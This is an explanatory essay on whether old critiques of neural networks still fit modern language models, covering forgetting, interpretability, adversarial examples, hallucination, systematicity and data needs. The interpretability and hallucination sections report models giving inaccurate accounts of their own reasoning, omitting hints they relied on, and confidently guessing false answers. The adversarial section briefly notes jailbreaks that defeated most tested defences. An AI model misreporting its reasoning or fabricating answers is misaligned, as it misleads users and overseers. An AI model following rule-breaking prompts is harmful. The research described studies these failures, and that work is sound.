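A single unit that adds its two weighted inputs shows why networks forget. Suppose both weights are 1, so the unit correctly outputs 2 when the input is (1, 1). It then has to learn to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The second input is 0, so the second weight stays at 1, while the first falls from 1 to 0. The unit's output is now correct for the new example, but it is 1 instead of 2 for the old one.

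Weights of 0 and 2 would have given the right answer to both examples. Training doesn't find them because the old example no longer counts towards the error. If training alternates between the two, the weights settle at 0 and 2.

Forgetting therefore requires that the old and new examples share weights and that the error include only the new examples. If the old input had been (0, 1), the two examples would have used different weights, and learning one would not have affected the other.

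Forgetting does not require backpropagation in the narrow sense. The unit in the example forgets, yet it has no hidden layer to pass an error back through. Grossberg comes close to conceding this when he writes that forgetting can occur in any algorithm that updates shared weights from the error on the current batch of data and ignores past batches.

Some researchers blamed the learning rule for the forgetting. In 1990 Chris Kortge changed backpropagation to make larger corrections where an input was unfamiliar, and the network forgot less. But French attributes the improvement to less overlap, and therefore less sharing, between the new patterns and the old ones.

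Sharing weights also allows a network to apply what it has learned to new cases. French tried to reduce this sharing by "sharpening" the hidden layer, which makes the most active units more active and the rest less so. Different examples then tend to use different units. The network then forgot less, as long as it didn't have too many patterns to learn. However, networks that use only a few units for each example generalise less well and are worse at telling examples apart.

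### How adaptive resonance avoids forgetting

Grossberg's alternative, adaptive resonance, mostly avoids the sharing. In a simple version, each input I is a list of features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Each category has a template w, which lists the features that its members have had in common. When an input arrives, the network picks the category that fits best and checks whether

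|I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ

Here I ∧ w is the list of features present in both I and w, the bars denote the number of features in a list, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 called the vigilance. The first category to pass takes I ∧ w as its new template. If none passes, I becomes the template of a new category.

Suppose a template is 11100 and the input is 11001. They share two of the input's three features, so the match is about 0.67. With a vigilance of 0.6, the network accepts the input and shrinks the template to 11000. With a vigilance of 0.8, it leaves the template unchanged and, if there is no better match, creates a new category.

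Each input changes only one template, so the other categories stay as they were. A template can also only lose features, so it can't keep changing forever. This solves the problem McCloskey and Cohen found without storing the old examples.

Grossberg lists many practical uses of adaptive resonance in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*. Boeing used it to search millions of parts when designing the 777, and other systems classify sonar signals or diagnose faults in power lines. Grossberg also describes a network that learned to tell edible mushrooms from very similar poisonous ones without catastrophic forgetting.

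Most of these tasks consist of sorting inputs into categories, and a language model has to do much more. Grossberg proposes a language system, ChatSOME, built from adaptive resonance and related models, but he only explains how the parts would fit together. His results show that a network can learn without catastrophic forgetting, but not that the same network could also write a computer program or translate a novel.

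### Forgetting in language models

Companies often adapt a pretrained language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. This resembles the second stage of the addition experiment, and it can also make the model forget what it learned earlier.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They then tested skills the models had before this training.

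The models learned the new tasks through reinforcement learning while keeping their old skills almost unchanged. When trained with supervised fine-tuning instead, they did equally well on the new tasks only by losing some of their old skills, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

Both methods use backpropagation, and both start from the same network. The difference lies in how far training moves the model's answers from the ones it would have given before. Shenfeld and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. If p(y) is the new probability of answer y and q(y) is the original one, the divergence is

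Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

One of their experiments used a small network that had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even. It could answer with any digit of the same parity, so "0" was a correct response to a picture of a 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original network gives "4" a probability of 50%, "0" a probability of 10%, and the wrong answer "7" a probability of 40%.

The nearest perfect solution drops the "7" and scales up the other two in proportion, to 83% and 17%. Its divergence from the original is about 0.51. If somebody instead trains the network on labels that call every even digit "0", it also gets everything right, but the divergence is about 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because the network trains on answers to which it already assigns high probability, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves towards whatever answers the labels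 contain.

In the digit experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the amount the weights had changed accounted for 58% at most. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. Both divergence figures use the direction from the original answers to the new ones, which is the opposite of the direction in the formula above. The mathematical argument for reinforcement learning uses the formula's direction, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment.

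The best evidence comes from a further test with the digits, in which Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of labels mattered more than the choice between the two training methods.

Backpropagation is hard to blame for the forgetting, since the amount of forgetting varied so much while backpropagation stayed the same. The results also don't fit Grossberg's description of forgetting as the sudden collapse of an unpredictable part of memory. The overall loss was fairly predictable, although the divergence doesn't show which skills will suffer. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift does more damage, and they haven't tested the largest models.

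Mixing in old data still reduces forgetting, as it did in 1989. Louis Béthune and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that language models largely stopped forgetting what they had learned in pretraining if just 1% of the fine-tuning data came from the pretraining data.

The evidence on size is less consistent. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks forget less, and that this benefit depended on pretraining. A year later Yun Luo and colleagues found that forgetting got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, possibly because the larger models had more to forget. The benefit of pretraining is an old finding. French describes an experiment in which Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a subject with regular patterns, such as language. Later learning then no longer caused catastrophic forgetting,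 because new examples mostly resembled ones the network had already seen.

### Avoiding the problem by not learning

Most language models avoid forgetting more simply, because their developers stop updating the weights once training ends. Pretraining mixes different kinds of text, much as McCloskey and Cohen mixed their sums when their network learned successfully. After training, the model gets new information from its prompt, which may include search results or notes saved from earlier work.

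Fixing a network's weights preserves what it has learned but prevents it from storing anything new in them. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Grossberg calls the underlying difficulty the stability–plasticity dilemma, because a system has to keep what it knows while remaining able to learn.

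Interference can occur even when everything is in the prompt. Behrouz and colleagues gave a model material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked it to translate phrases into English. It did reasonably well with one language at a time. When it had to learn one after the other, its performance dropped sharply, even though its weights had not changed.

Their proposed remedy, a design called Hope, updates some blocks of a network often, so that they adapt quickly to new text, and others rarely. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it, and the network can restore it to the fast block. With three extra levels of memory, the model almost regained its single-language performance after learning both languages. Versions of Hope built on models with up to 8 billion parameters also did better at learning new categories of customer queries than the method of Kirkpatrick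 and colleagues, which slows learning on important weights.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's announcement of this work, said the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper itself says more cautiously that the problem is not "solved" in general, and that some forgetting is a natural consequence of fitting new information into a network of limited capacity.

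A real solution to forgetting would let a model keep learning for years from whatever data arrives, without losing useful knowledge or needing old data. Nobody has shown this in a large language model. Grossberg is therefore right that the problem remains, but the experiments give little support to his view of the cause, because Hope and the models that forget less with reinforcement learning still learn by gradient descent.

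### How much can researchers explain?

Grossberg also argues that nobody can tell why a deep network made a particular prediction. In his networks, the template of each category shows which features mattered. In one version, researchers can read the trained weights as rules of the form "if these features are present, then predict this".

Backpropagation can produce a network that people fully understand, such as the symmetry network of 1986, which has 17 parameters. A language model is harder to explain, partly because it has billions of parameters and partly because each of its units usually takes part in many unrelated patterns.

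Interpretability researchers try to separate these patterns. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme. They then traced how features influence one another and checked the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

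For example, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This account of the model's steps explains one answer, because it correctly predicted the effect of swapping the features.

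The method also showed that the model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the approximate size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Another Anthropic study from 2025 gave reasoning models hints to the right answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

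These explanations are still partial. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only a fraction of what the model was doing. Explaining its response to a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The method also doesn't explain why the model paid attention to one word rather than another. Researchers can now explain some steps in some answers, but they are far from being able to check a whole model as they would check a list of rules.

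Later in 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which almost all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The parts that did simple tasks were then small enough to understand completely. One such task was choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the approach is not yet practical for large models. But they also learned by backpropagation, which is good evidence that opacity depends heavily on how a network is connected.

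### Adversarial examples

Networks also have a weakness that the critics of the 1980s didn't know about. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. After such changes, AlexNet labelled photographs of different things, including a school bus, as ostriches. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even if they had a different number of layers or were trained on different examples.

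These images are called adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker can run backpropagation as usual but continue one step further, to the input. This gives the slope of the error with respect to each pixel, which shows which way to change the pixel to increase the error.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained why tiny changes can have such large effects. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, and the average size of its weights is m. If an attacker changes every input by ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, then the sum rises by

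ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If ε and m are both 0.01, the sum rises by about 15, which can move a sigmoid's output from almost 0 to almost 1. With 100 inputs, the same change would raise the sum by only 0.01. Random changes of the same size to the large image would also have little effect on the sum, because most of them would cancel out.

By this reasoning, a classifier should be vulnerable even without hidden layers or backpropagation. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this by attacking a simple handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer. They used larger changes that still left the digits readable, and the classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. The networks of the 1980s were probably vulnerable too, although nobody had looked. This is some evidence that old and new networks share weaknesses, but not that backpropagation causes them.

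The problem persists, and language models are similarly vulnerable to text designed to make them break their rules. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

### Confident false answers

McCloskey and Cohen took the number closest to their network's output as its answer, so it always gave one. A language model can write "I don't know", but it often makes up a false answer instead, which can be as fluent as a true one.

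The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, and calculates the rate as a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The firm published results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Tested | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
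|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |

A low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer more questions correctly, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The models also ran at different levels of effort. Still, the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. All of these models use backpropagation, so it can't explain why their rates differ so much. It could contribute to a problem they all have, but most of the guessing must depend on other choices, such as what a company rewards in training.

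Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing. If tests instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with a 50% chance of being right would lose one point on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only if the chance was above 75%.

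The rate can change a lot between OpenAI models. On a test called SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. By Artificial Analysis's measure, when the older model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 99% of the time, compared with 33% for the newer one.

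Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The model's features for declining were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers asked about an invented person, the model declined. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of the AlexNet paper, which he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Backpropagation can make such a refusal stronger or weaker, depending on which answers the developer rewards.

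## Do today's networks still need huge amounts of data and fail to apply rules to new cases?

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known philosophical objection to the networks of the 1980s in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise one line without learning the next. A speaker builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rule, so anyone able to say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and argued that thoughts must have parts in the same way that sentences do.

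A neural network can be like the phrase book. In 1987 Hinton suggested representing a person's role in an event with features that each combine an identity with a role, such as "John as the one who loves". Nothing in that scheme connects this feature to "John as the one who is loved", so a network could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that somebody could wire a network to have both. But it would be just as easy to wire a network with only one, so they thought networks could not explain why people always have both. At best, they thought, a network might be the hardware that runs a system of symbols and rules.

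*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. Either networks can't match human behaviour on tasks that require combining familiar parts, or they match it by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbol system explains the behaviour. Experiments can test only the first option, because only it predicts that networks will fail.

### The connectionist reply

The philosopher David Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument ruled out too much. Everyone agrees that a network can implement an ordinary computer, and that such a computer can handle sentences systematically, but in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) he found nothing in the argument that would exempt such a network. He traced the mistake to their main example, in which each concept has its own unit. If the units for "John", "loves" and "the girl" simply switch on together, the network can't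 tell who loves whom. But most researchers were interested in distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units and can represent it differently depending on its role.

Paul Smolensky had proposed one way to do this. Give each person a vector f and each role a vector r, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, and add up the resulting tables:

S = Σ f rᵀ

Suppose John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Then the table for "John loves the girl" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the table for "the girl loves John" has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two sentences use the same parts but have different tables, and multiplying either table by the vector for "lover" returns the person who loves. Each table is the same kind of sum as in Schmidhuber's fast weights, with roles as the keys and people as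 the values.

A network can represent sentences systematically, but Smolensky had to design it that way. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that he agreed with his opponents that symbol systems achieve systematicity with almost no extra effort, while networks need considerable ingenuity. That left open whether an ordinary network could learn systematicity from examples.

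### Copying even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Gary Marcus (1998) tested whether a network could apply a very simple rule to new cases. The network, which had ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, had to copy a ten-digit binary number. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0.

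The tenth output unit doesn't learn to copy because of how the update rule changes its weights. An output unit's δ is its output minus its target, times the slope of its activation curve at that output. The error's gradient for each incoming weight is this δ times the activity of the unit the weight comes from. The tenth unit's target is 0 in every training example, so if its output is 0.5, its δ is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A positive δ lowers the bias and the weights from all active hidden units, so every example pushes the unit's output toward 0. The other nine output units learn to copy, but their targets don't affect the tenth unit's δ.

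The input side has a similar problem because the last input is always 0. The slopes for its weights are therefore always δ × 0 = 0, and those weights keep their random starting values. Adding hidden units or layers didn't help.

Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer was reasonable, since the last digit had been 0 in every example. But people shown a shorter version of the problem consistently copied the final 1. He also tried giving the network experience with odd numbers, by first teaching it to copy all the numbers and then teaching it to reverse the even ones. It still couldn't reverse the odd ones.

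Backpropagation is only half of the explanation. The other half is that each position has its own weights. Suppose instead that all ten positions use a single weight w to connect each input to its own output. The slope for w is then a sum over positions,

∂E/∂w = Σⱼ δⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the input at position j and δⱼ is the δ of the output unit there. The first nine positions teach w to copy. The tenth position uses the same w, so it copies a 1 the first time it sees one. Convolutional networks already shared weights across positions in the 1980s, and Transformers do so too.

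Marcus considered a similar solution, a tiny network that moves along the number one digit at a time. He agreed that it would work, but said it merely implemented the symbolic instruction "copy each digit". That may be a good reply to somebody who wants to explain the mind without symbols, but it doesn't help the repackaging argument, because changing the network's design removes this weakness even if the learning procedure stays the same.

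### Jump twice

Sharing weights isn't enough to make a network apply harder rules to new cases. For *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni built a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 commands. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which use the same weights for every word, and reported the best result on each test.

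| What was new in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which the network had seen only as a command by itself | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which the network had seen only as a command by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network was trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and it learned to carry out the single command "jump", but it failed on "jump twice". It did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appeared in many training sequences for other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only alone.

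Even the successes were odd. One network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left", though a person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also saw that the "jump" test might be unfair, since the network had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training commands. The score rose to 38.3% with 8 of these combinations and to 88.4% with 32. The network could generalise, but it needed many examples where a person would probably need none.

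Other researchers then tried changing the network. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a recurrent network that handles word order separately from word meanings.

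### Practice with new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got a much bigger improvement by changing the training instead. They trained a small standard Transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. In every language, the network saw some example phrases with their meanings, then had to interpret new phrases. Because a word's meaning changed from one language to the next, the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to work them out from the examples.

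People and the network then took the same test. Four of its seven invented words stood for coloured circles, and the other three were instructions, such as "repeat the previous colour three times". After 14 examples, 25 people answered 80.7% of the new questions correctly, and the network averaged 82.4%. The best version of the network got everything right when it always chose its most probable answer. The network's weights didn't change during the test.

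The match with people is a little less surprising than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make some of the mistakes people make. The SCAN results are better evidence of improvement because they don't involve imitating people. A Transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong after ordinary training, but only 0.22% wrong after the new training, in which the words kept swapping meanings. The network still used standard parts, so nearly all the improvement came from the new training examples.

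However, the network got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had seen in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but won't by itself let a standard network handle tasks that don't.

In 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the most systematic version of the network and found that the range was narrower than the original test suggested. They kept Lake and Baroni's example phrases and changed only the final question, trying 100 new questions, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

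The model's accuracy also depended on details that should make no difference. On one question, it was right 62% of the time when the word it had seen only by itself meant green, but 16% when that word meant yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

The most revealing test involved repetition. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat twice", though its accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose towards eight. It couldn't learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either, although its training had included both three and five. This network is more sophisticated than the one that couldn't copy odd numbers, but it has a similar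 problem with values that were missing from its training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give their new questions to people, so we don't know how much better people would do, though it is hard to believe an adult would fail at "repeat once". They also tested a tiny network with a vocabulary of only a few invented words and colours, which limits what we can conclude about large language models. The closest evidence on those is GPT-4's score of 58% on the original task in 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since.

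They also object on philosophical grounds that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic, which good test scores can't supply. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise separates systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that networks still lack the human kind of systematicity. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers a network as a theory of the mind. But whether today's networks have the same practical weaknesses as those of the 1980s depends on their behaviour. Better training data has eliminated the failure on SCAN's "jump" test, while small networks still have difficulty applying rules outside the range of their training.

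### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute in 2025 concerned much larger models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. They report that the models did well up to a certain level of difficulty and failed completely beyond it.

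One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so anyone who has learned it can in principle solve every case. The models failed even when the prompt gave them an explicit procedure. They also wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit.

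A collapse in the score doesn't have to mean a collapse in reasoning. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and that one wrong move spoils the solution. Its chance of a perfect solution is then 0.999 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model in this example is equally reliable at every size, yet its score falls almost to zero. That can't fully explain Apple's results, because it doesn't explain why a model would write less as the puzzle gets harder.

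Replies appeared within days. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which for 15 disks leaves only about two tokens for each of the 32,767 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, when asked instead for a short computer program that prints the moves, solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. These tests were preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. But knowing a general procedure and expressing it correctly is a large part of what critics of neural networks said they couldn't do.

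Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a worse flaw, because some versions of it can't be solved. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models were still marked down for failing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable versions, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time. Lack of space doesn't explain this trouble, since eight disks take only 255 moves.

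Apple's critics were therefore right about River Crossing, but Apple was at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi. The models of early 2025 knew the procedure but couldn't reliably write out the moves. Letting a model run its own program mostly removes this weakness, because it no longer has to write them out. Apple's results also can't show a general limit on long reasoning, given the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

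Puzzles with unfamiliar rules are a better test of generalisation. In the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. When the second edition came out in March 2025, the leading models solved a few per cent of the puzzles, while people averaged about 60%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%.

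Much of this improvement came from training models to reason at length and giving them more computing power to do it. Familiarity with the puzzles probably helped too. The foundation that runs the test noticed an earlier Gemini 3 model using the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. As with Lake and Baroni's miniature languages, a rule that looks new can be partly familiar to a model that has practised on similar puzzles. The weakness is much reduced, but a high score on one family of puzzles doesn't show that it has gone.

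### A hundred million words

Critics also complain that networks need far too many examples, which Marcus listed first among his ten concerns in 2018. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you know at once whether you have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from such a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. He contrasted it with seven-month-old babies, who can learn a simple abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up speech.

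This combines two separate needs, for data during pretraining and for examples of each new task afterwards.

Today's networks still need enormous amounts of pretraining data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also sees and touches things, talks to people, and has a brain shaped by evolution. A child also doesn't learn dozens of languages and most of what is on the web.

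Since 2023, a competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a network can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, and the tests cover grammar, simple language understanding and generalisation. In the first year, according to Alex Warstadt and the other organisers, the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words. Their designers had changed both the network and the way it trained. Attempts to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text mostly failed.

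So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn English grammar. But the small models needed a lot of computation for the amount of text they had. In the 2024 competition, the organisers found that entries which used more computation generally did better, which suggests that extra computation can make up for some missing data. The tests also measure little factual knowledge, and no model can learn facts that aren't in its text. General-purpose models still need a lot of text, and companies have met this need by collecting more of it and selecting it more carefully.

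The number of examples needed after pretraining has changed far more. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes an experiment in which people, given fewer than ten examples, learned to recognise new objects faster than the best convolutional networks tested. But a current language model can use a word like "schmister" as soon as its prompt contains the definition, without changing its parameters, so Marcus's objection to the networks of 2018 no longer holds in this case.

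However, this speed depends on earlier training. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* calls the need for "implausible volumes of data" a well-known limitation, and describes training on many different tasks as one way to prepare a network for new ones. Lake and Baroni's network is a small-scale case. It learned a new language from only 14 examples, but it had already practised on 100,000 other languages.

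Learning from a prompt also works better than learning the same fact by changing the weights. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*." The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they did no better than chance. When the fact was in the prompt, they could answer that question too. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

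Language models can fail to reverse a fact they have learned, much as networks did in the 1980s. Marcus had pointed out that Hinton's family-tree network, trained on the fact that Cain's sibling is Abel, couldn't conclude that Abel's sibling is Cain and had to learn each direction separately. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta greatly reduced the problem in language models by also training them on text with the order reversed. This method adds the missing direction to the training data, whereas a person who learns that Cain's brother is Abel can infer the reverse.

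## What can today's networks do that earlier ones could not, and did the critics foresee it?

Today's networks generalise well even when they have enough parameters to memorise all their training data. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt and reason at length about hard problems. Nobody had reported a network that did any of this by 1986, but each ability has at least a partial precursor from around that time.

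### Networks that could memorise everything

Hanson and Hinton both found it strange that a network able to memorise random answers will learn the real pattern when there is one. Zhang, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother) and colleagues made this puzzle famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained networks on the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes. Then they gave every photograph a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can only get the training images right by memorising them.

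| | Convolutional network | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,649,402 | 1,209,866 |
| Real labels, new images | 85.75% correct | 50.51% correct |
| Random labels, training images | 100% correct | 99.34% correct |
| Random labels, new images | 9.78% correct | 10.61% correct |

Memorising was also easy, since training took only a little longer than with real labels. Zhang and his co-authors showed that 2n + d parameters are enough to memorise the labels of n images of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000, and the smaller network in the table has more than ten times as many. Their network uses d weights to turn each image into a single number, which puts the images in order along a line. The other 2n parameters set the bend and slope of one ReLU per image. Each ReLU bends just before its image, and the slopes can be set one at a time so that each image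 gets its label.

Statisticians had often explained good generalisation by limited capacity. If a type of model can't fit random labels, then a good fit to real labels suggests that it has found a real pattern. When a network can fit any labels, a good fit alone doesn't suggest this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that we can't explain such networks' generalisation by saying that training only ever reaches simple functions, because the networks would then have failed to fit the random labels.

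A better explanation is that training can reach complicated solutions but tends to find simple ones. Take a unit that outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs, and a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 5. Weights of 2.5 and 0 fit it exactly, and so do 0 and 5, or 100 and −195. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at 0, the first is always twice the second. Training ends at 2 and 1, the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though nothing in the training procedure penalizes large weights.

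This preference can make a larger model better than a smaller one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer is always 1, but a model learns from two examples, the second mislabelled as 1.2. The model has one weight for each input, and when several solutions fit equally well, it uses the one with the smallest weights. The table shows how it does on a new case as it gets more inputs.

| Weights | First example | Second example | New case | Answer | Error |
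|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.1 | 1, 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1.1, 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1.1, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

With one weight, the model can't fit both labels and predicts their average. With two, only the weights −1 and 2 fit, and they turn a small mistake in one label into a large error on the new case. With three or four, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the set with the smallest weights gives a smaller error. As weights are added, the error falls, rises until the model can just fit the data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this "double descent" in 2019. In real networks, the error can fall lower the second time than the first.

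Double descent isn't new, though. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to an experiment that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989, using classifiers trained by linear regression. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also finds it in work from 1989 and lists LeCun among those who described it soon afterwards.

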